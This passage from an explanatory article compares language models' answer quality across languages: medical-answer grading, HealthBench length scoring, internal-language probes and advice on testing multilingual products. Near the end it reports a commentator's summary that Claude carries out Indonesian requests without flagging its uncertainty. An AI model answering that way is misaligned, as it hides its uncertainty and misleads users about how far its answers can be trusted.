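GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, by comparing them with those in the original collections, and people double-checked only some of its grades. A model that is weak in Hindi may grade Hindi badly too. If it wrongly rejected a fifth of the acceptable Hindi answers and caught all the bad ones, the true share of bad answers, $u$, would satisfy

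$$u + 0.2(1-u) = 0.45$$

which gives 31%. That is still about three times the English figure, so grading errors of this size would shrink the gap without removing it.

The study can't separate the possible causes. Mohit Chandra, one of its leaders, said that errors in the Chinese and Hindi translations may have contributed, and that scientific terms are especially hard to translate. Chandra also said that most medical education is in English, even in many countries where most people speak another language. A model could therefore have learned less medicine in Hindi, regardless of how its middle layers process language.

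Failures were easier to recognise in MedAlpaca, a smaller model specially trained on medical texts. More than 67% of its answers in the three other languages were irrelevant or contradictory. When the researchers asked in Hindi about the outlook for chronic kidney disease, it gave a general answer and then kept repeating the phrase "at the last stage". It sometimes answered Chinese or Hindi questions in English, or did not answer them at all.

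GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its 45% is not a reliable estimate for a current chatbot. Developers now test health answers with HealthBench, a public collection of 5,000 conversations with patients and more than 48,000 criteria written by experts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 60% for Fable 5.1 after a correction for length, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic used Claude as the grader. More importantly, each score combines all the conversations, so it doesn't show whether the Hindi gap has closed.

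Splitting the score by language would raise a new difficulty, because OpenAI measures length in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points, and shorter ones gain 2.99 points for every 500 characters below 2,000. Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same thing. If a 2,000-character English answer came to 700 characters in Chinese, the Chinese version would gain

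$$\frac{2000 - 700}{500} \times 2.99 \approx 7.8 \text{ points}$$

for identical advice. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the older GPT-5.5 on the same measure is only 1.8 points. A fair comparison would need a separate length rule for each language, and graders who read each language well.

The risk involves safety as well as accuracy, since public multilingual evaluations have found that chatbots apply their safeguards less consistently in some languages than in others.

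### Why a score gap doesn't show routing through English

Either a weak grasp of Yoruba or poor internal translation could explain Haiku 5.5's 87%, so a gap in scores does not by itself show that a model processes other languages through English.

The absence of a gap is no better as evidence. A model that translated perfectly would do as well in Chinese as in English, and so would a compound model that never used English for a Chinese question. Fable 5.2's score of 99.6% in Chinese is compatible with either, and mainly rules out a model that loses a lot in translation.

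Bayazit and colleagues ranked their models by accuracy on INCLUDE and compared this ranking with their probe readings. Models that were better at other languages tended to show less English internally, but this ability alone didn't determine at which layers the signals appeared or how they changed. In some of the most multilingual models, the geometric probe gave its highest probability to a language that was neither English nor the language of the question.

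### When to ask in English

Asking a leading model in English instead of Spanish, French or Chinese should make almost no difference to the quality of its answers on general subjects. English is more likely to help when the user's language is low-resource, the model is small and the subject is the same everywhere, such as chemistry or arithmetic. It helps only if the user can write the question precisely in English and understand the reply. This is consistent with the experiments with translating first, where the gains were large in Swahili and very small in Spanish.

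The local language is a better choice than English when the answer depends on local wording or circumstances. A question about a Chinese custom, a Brazilian tax form or an Indonesian idiom can lose its meaning in translation, and the newest commercial models usually answer questions about local culture better in the local language. The local language is also better for text that other people will read, so someone who needs a formal Chinese letter should ask for it in Chinese and name the conventions that matter.

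Important questions are worth asking in both languages so that the answers can be compared. The model that gets 92 of 100 questions right in English gets only 80 right in Yoruba. At most eight of its 20 wrong Yoruba answers can also be wrong in English, so a comparison would expose at least 12 of them. Disagreement shows where to look further, though not which answer is right. Agreement is only weak reassurance, because the model may have learned the same mistake in both languages.

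Even someone who reads English slowly can quickly compare the names, numbers, units and negations in the two versions. A medicine dose that differs between them is a reason to ask a pharmacist. For facts about a person or place, giving the model the name in its original spelling can help a little, and giving it the relevant document helps much more.

Users should not rely on a confident tone. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan summarises Anthropic's study of Claude's values as finding that Claude carries out requests in Indonesian without flagging its uncertainty. This is a commentator's simplification of a statistical difference, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask the model directly what it is unsure of and what evidence it has.

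Developers have more control. Anthropic advises them to state the output language in the system prompt instead of letting the model infer it, and to submit text in its native script rather than in Latin transliteration. For more fluent writing, they can ask the model to write idiomatically, as a native speaker would. For low-resource languages, the table of Claude scores suggests that choosing a stronger model matters more than any of these steps, though the extra tokens those languages need will add to the cost.

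Anthropic also recommends testing every language that a product supports. The size of the test depends on the gap a developer wants to find. With $n$ separate questions in each language, the standard error of the difference between 92% and 80% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{n}}$$

With 150 questions per language, the standard error is about four points, so a 12-point drop would usually be detectable. Detecting a one-point drop at two standard errors would take about 6,000 questions per language. Few companies can afford that for 40 languages, but most can collect 150 real questions from their own users and pay native speakers to check the answers. If a model grades the answers instead, native speakers should at least check a sample of its grades in each language.
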